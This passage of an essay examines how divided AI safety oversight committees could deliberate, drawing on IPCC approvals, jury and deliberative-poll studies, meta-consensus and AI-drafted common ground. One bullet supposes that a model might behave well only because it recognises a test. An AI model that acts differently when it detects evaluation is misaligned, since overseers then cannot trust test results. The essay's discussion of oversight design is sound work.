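Berlin was unusual. In 2016, Katharine Mach and three colleagues compared successive drafts of the summaries and found that they usually grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53%. They shrank mainly where a subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. Delegates may also weaken a text by adding qualifications, so the study is better evidence that governments don't delete text wholesale than that they don't soften it.

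Scientists can soften their conclusions even without pressure from governments. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought the published research gave no sound basis for estimating it. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer found that disagreement about the West Antarctic ice sheet had helped to keep the worst possibilities out of the projection. In 2013 the same researchers and Keynyn Brysse argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because they fear looking alarmist more than being too cautious.

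The IPCC's best-known mistake, an exaggerated 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, appeared in a chapter that governments had not approved line by line. This suggests that close scrutiny can remove errors as well as uncomfortable truths. Approval also has a political benefit, because a government that has accepted every sentence finds it harder to dismiss the report later.

For AI, the risk of softening matters most at the extremes. The case for caution rests largely on outcomes that many experts consider improbable, and a group seeking wording everyone can accept will be tempted to omit them. The permissive side could also lose if a vague warning that nobody opposed became grounds for halting a harmless model.

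Climate researchers have tried reporting the spread of expert opinion. In a study published in 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked ice specialists separately to estimate how much ice sheets would raise sea level by 2100, then combined the answers. The median was 29 centimetres, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 84.

An AI oversight body could likewise ask its experts for private estimates before any discussion and publish all of them. It should not reduce them to a single average. In the 2023 project, the final estimates average about 12%, roughly half the concerned group's average and 26 times the sceptics'.

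## What deliberation changes in a divided group

Discussion can change how a divided group decides even if most members keep their opinions. It affects who speaks, how carefully members examine the evidence and which compromises they think of. Most research on deliberation has studied juries and groups of ordinary citizens, who usually have less at stake than the members of an AI oversight body.

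### How the voting rule affects the discussion

For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed 69 mock juries the same film of a murder trial, in which a man had stabbed another outside a bar and claimed self-defence. The 828 jurors came from real jury pools in Massachusetts. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes of twelve, and a third needed eight. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, gives the main results:

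| | Unanimity | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average discussion | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Guilty of first-degree murder | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Guilty of second-degree murder | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Guilty of manslaughter | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| No verdict (hung jury) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The juries that needed unanimity talked for almost twice as long as those that needed eight votes, and they more often failed to reach a verdict. But the most common verdict was the same under all three rules.

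Members of small factions spoke more when the jury had to be unanimous, according to Moss (1984), in *Book Review*. When unanimity was not required, the discussion was more adversarial, "even combative", perhaps because the larger faction could win without answering everyone. In juries that needed unanimity, about a third of the discussion of reasonable doubt came after one side had eight votes. In more than 30% of those juries, the final verdict differed from the one those eight had favoured. An eight-vote rule would have let those juries stop before they changed their minds.

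Hastie and his co-authors thought first-degree murder was too harsh a verdict in this case, and they blamed lower voting thresholds for the juries that reached it. Saltzburg replied that a reasonable jury could have reached any of the available verdicts, and that the juries needing ten votes happened to start with more members who favoured first-degree murder. Sixteen juries began with at least four members who favoured it. None of the five that needed unanimity convicted on that charge, while four of the other eleven did. If the rule made no difference, all four convictions would still fall among those eleven about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that unanimity prevents mistakes.

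Real jurors have more reason to listen, because their verdict counts. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) studied videotapes of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where six of the eight jurors had to agree on a verdict. Most juries debated seriously, and 33 reached unanimous verdicts anyway. But one foreperson told the only dissenter, "All right, no offense, but we are going to ignore you." On another jury, the majority misread a legal instruction that the dissenter had read correctly, and stopped discussing it once they had enough votes. The holdouts' positions were often reasonable. In the cases that ended with holdouts, the judge would have sided with the majority in eight and with the holdouts in six.

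These studies also suggest that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model is limited because its jurors vote without talking first. In the model, a unanimity rule leads jurors to hide what they know.

Requiring unanimity can give more speaking time to people who are outnumbered by something other than opinion, such as gender. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five with varying numbers of men and women. Each group discussed how to share out money its members would earn, then decided by majority rule or unanimity. An equal share of the speaking time would have been 20% each. A lone woman took 13% under majority rule and 18% under unanimity, while a lone man took 18% under majority rule and 29% under unanimity.

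Unanimity therefore helped whoever was outnumbered, which made groups with one woman more equal and groups with one man less equal. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when a few women took part under majority rule, they received more negative than positive interruptions and lost influence as a result. A lone cautious or permissive member of an AI committee might also benefit from unanimity, although these experiments varied members' sex and not their views.

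Requiring unanimity would often paralyse a committee with settled blocs, so such a committee should seek some of unanimity's benefit in other ways. The mock juries with lower thresholds tended to vote early and then argue for their sides, while those that needed unanimity more often discussed the evidence first. A committee could ban all votes, including straw polls, until members have gone through the test results together. Saltzburg proposed telling jurors to keep deliberating, even after they have enough votes, until everyone has spoken and further discussion would not change the verdict. The experiment did not test such an instruction, so nobody knows how much of the difference it would remove.

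### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities. Residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three subjects, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in the anonymous answers they gave afterwards.

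Researchers have two main explanations for group polarisation, the tendency of a group that already leans one way to move further that way after discussion. One is that most of the arguments members hear favour that side. The other is that members compare themselves with each other and move in the direction the group seems to approve of. If the cautious and permissive blocs of an AI committee each meet privately before a vote, they may come back further apart.

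A much larger experiment had the opposite result. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas called "America in One Room". Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with 844 people who answered the same questions but did not take part. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. Democrats and Republicans had started far apart on 26 of the proposals, including these:

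| Proposal | Democrats (before, after) | Republicans (before, after) | Gap (before, after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 | 3.8, 2.3 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9, 1.8 | 7.5, 5.7 | 5.7, 3.9 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3, 6.3 | 3.3, 2.6 | 5.1, 3.8 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.6, 5.0 |

(Rounding explains small differences between the averages and the gaps.)

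The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. Often only one party moved towards the middle. Members of each party also felt 13 or 14 points warmer towards the other on a 100-point scale, starting from about 20.

Across all 26 proposals, the average gap fell by about a quarter, from about 3.9 points to 3.0. It fell by about a third on immigration but by only 9% on the environment, where most of the proposals concerned climate change. Disputes about climate policy, like those about AI risk, depend partly on forecasts of harm, so the gap on an AI committee may narrow less than the headline results suggest.

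Sunstein (2000), one of the Colorado researchers, had already noticed that Fishkin's earlier groups did not systematically polarise. He credited their unusual setting, in which organisers gave people material on each issue. The Dallas event had several other features that the Colorado groups lacked. Organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, so most participants met people who disagreed with them. Trained moderators made sure each group considered arguments on both sides, and experts who disagreed with one another answered the groups' questions. Participants never had to reach a joint decision.

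The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most. Private answers can't be the whole explanation, since the Colorado participants also gave them. Reading material probably isn't the whole explanation either, because Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier trials in which people who received information without discussion barely changed their views.

A smaller gap also doesn't prove that anyone has become wiser. A better standard, described by Luskin, Sood and colleagues in *Deliberative Distortions?*, is whether people move towards the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe those opinions, so it is hard to tell whether people changed their minds because they learned something or because they felt pressure to conform.

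Most of the change in Dallas did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined participants' answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, but only 0.34 points of that shift remained ten months later. On the economy, a shift of 0.53 points to the right shrank to 0.07. The lasting effect on policy views, compared with the control group, seems to have been close to zero, although participants still voted differently from the control group a year later.

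This fading matters little to a committee that votes within days of its discussion. It matters more if members settle their general approach in January and apply it to a model in November, after ten months of talking mainly to people who share their views.

### The same decision for different reasons

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in a 1995 article. For example, three people might vote to protect an endangered species because one believes humans have duties to nature, another wants to keep an ecosystem stable and the third hopes to find new medicines.

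Suppose the seven-member safety committee is considering a model that finds security flaws in hospital computers. Someone proposes releasing it to 20 hospitals for six months and recording everything it does. The permissive members agree because hospitals need protection now, and the cautious members agree because a small release lets researchers study the model before many people depend on it. The undecided member, who worries most about misuse by staff, likes the records. If the members had first tried to agree on the probability of a catastrophe, they might never have reached the proposal.

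This differs from the vote trading that internet engineers try to prevent, because every member supports this decision on its merits. Its main weakness is that it gives members no way to settle the next decision. If the six months pass without an incident, the permissive members will see a case for a general release, while the cautious members may think that 20 hospitals were too few to reveal anything. The first agreement therefore needs an expiry date and a default outcome.

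A committee that publishes one vague justification would also mislead outsiders about how much its members agree. It could instead publish the decision and its conditions as a joint text, and let each member add their own reasons.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed another aim in 2006, which they called meta-consensus. Members who reach it still disagree about the decision, but they agree on what they are disagreeing about. It has three forms:

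- **Normative meta-consensus** means accepting that the other side's values are legitimate. A cautious member might accept that delays to useful medicines matter, while still giving more weight to preventing a catastrophe.
- **Epistemic meta-consensus** means accepting that the other side's factual beliefs are credible. A permissive member might accept that a model could behave well only because it recognises a test, while thinking this unlikely.
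- **Preference meta-consensus** means agreeing on which options are available and how they relate to one another.

The last form can prevent the voting cycles that let a chair control the result. In the earlier example, the members chose between a full release, a release to selected partners and a halt. The cycle arose because the cautious bloc ranked the partner release last, fearing that outsiders couldn't examine the model.

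Suppose the discussion brings out this fear, and the company agrees to let outside researchers examine the model during a partner release. The cautious members still want a halt most, but they now prefer a partner release to a full one. Everyone then sees the partner release as a middle option. It beats both alternatives 4–3, because the undecided member joins the permissive bloc against a halt and the cautious bloc against a full release. Nobody has changed their first choice, but the chair can no longer change the winner by reordering the votes. If the rules require five votes, the partner release still fails.

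In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found some evidence, in a set of Fishkin's deliberative polls, that more participants ranked the options along a shared scale after discussion than before. The increase was larger on subjects the public had not already debated at length. AI risk was once such a subject, but members of an oversight body have usually argued about it for years.

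Meta-consensus is also hard to reach if one bloc thinks the other's fears are imaginary. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk learned to describe their opponents' arguments well, which suggests that some people can reach at least partial meta-consensus. But members could use the idea to exclude opponents by declaring that only certain beliefs are credible enough to discuss. A charter could prevent this by letting any two members put a concern on the agenda without the majority's approval.

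### AI-drafted common ground

In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, published experiments with an AI system that helps groups find common ground. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion gives decisions their legitimacy. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
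2. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings as if counting votes in an election.
4. The members criticise the leading draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, a randomly chosen participant also wrote statements for the group, and members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. They rated its statements as clearer and less biased, and their views often moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while keeping the majority's position. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

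The 56% figure shows that the machine did somewhat better than an untrained participant, not that it could replace a professional mediator. Members never spoke to one another, so they couldn't ask what evidence an opponent had for a belief. The machine doesn't check facts, so a statement that incorporates everybody's claims may include false ones.

A divided AI committee could use such a system to draft an incompletely theorised agreement. But a sentence that all seven members accept may be too vague to guide a decision, as can happen when governments approve climate summaries line by line. The person who chooses the question also still has the power to set the agenda. If the company under review supplies the model, the company may influence how the committee describes its own disagreement, even unintentionally. Each bloc should therefore be able to reject a draft and write its own.

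People may also distrust discussions run by AI. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that participants were less willing to join such discussions and expected them to be worse. Those who already had a favourable view of AI minded less. On an AI oversight body, the cautious members might therefore be the first to object to an AI mediator.

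### Public assemblies on AI

Governments, companies and campaigners have asked groups of ordinary people to deliberate about AI. Eleven members of the British public followed events around the 2023 AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, on a larger exercise in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small online groups. Most accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know about it. In 2025, the lab and several technology companies held a similar forum on AI agents for about 500 people in the United States and India. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than making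 medical or financial decisions. They were more willing to accept agents making those decisions if users kept control.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, tried a method with less discussion in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI model's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their votes, and the organisers chose rules that had support in both. This resembles a concurrent majority, except that the groups were based on votes instead of labels people had chosen. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules. The method left out the proposals that divided the two groups most, which raise the questions a deadlocked committee has to answer.

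These exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy productively, but they gave participants no power over a developer. The organisers chose the questions, and the companies or governments could ignore the answers. The participants also discussed general rules, not whether a company should release a particular model despite inconclusive tests.

A randomly selected assembly could help a committee that agrees on the technical facts but is divided over how much risk to accept. A charter might let three of seven members refer such a question to an assembly and require the committee to answer its advice in writing. Organising an assembly can take months, so the charter would also need to set a default outcome for the meantime.

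### Members with reputations to protect

The people in most of these studies had little to lose by changing their minds. The voters in Dallas answered confidentially and went home on Sunday. Members of an AI oversight body may have built careers on a view of AI risk and may depend on colleagues or funders who share it. Even members with no financial interest can damage their reputations by admitting a mistake.

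Psychological research supports this objection. Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their views to strangers thought more self-critically if they had not yet committed to a position. Those who had already stated a position mostly looked for ways to defend it. Most experts on AI risk stated their positions long before joining a committee.

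A committee can at least avoid asking for new commitments by having members discuss the evidence on a particular model before anyone announces how they will vote. Members could also meet in private and publish their votes and reasons afterwards. Jürg Steiner and three colleagues, who scored debates in several national parliaments for a 2004 book, found that politicians treated one another with more respect when they met in private. But outsiders can't see whether a member in a private meeting changed position because of an argument or because of pressure from the company. Publishing each member's reasons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

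Randomly selecting citizens would avoid the problem of established reputations, but they would depend more on others to explain the technical evidence. A body could combine experts and citizens by having the experts present the evidence and the citizens decide how much risk is acceptable. The experts would then have less say in the decision, but they would have more power to frame the question.

### Who writes the briefing

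Whoever prepares the briefing can influence the result without having a vote. In 2007, the British government hired a research company to run public meetings on new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace complained about the information participants received, and the market research industry's standards board ruled in 2008 that some of it was misleading or unbalanced.

The organisers in Dallas took more care. Their briefing gave arguments for and against each proposal, and a nonpartisan advisory committee and experts with opposing views checked it. Groups could send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers during the weekend. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence them. That is reassuring about the moderators but less so about the briefing, because participants can't easily notice what a briefing leaves out.

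The choice of subjects also affects how opinions shift. Participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four subjects, and Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that deliberation can move people in either direction, depending on which issues the organisers select. A company could similarly steer its safety committee by having it discuss a model's benefits before the vote and its risks only afterwards.

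Briefings are especially difficult in AI oversight because the developer usually knows far more about the model than anyone else. A committee could let each bloc choose one writer. The two writers would write a joint account of the facts they both accept, and each would add a section on what is in dispute. Members who belong to neither bloc could add their own section. If the writers can't agree on the joint account by a set date, the committee would receive both versions. The writers would also need access to the full test results, because if they saw only the developer's summary, the developer would decide what the briefing could contain.
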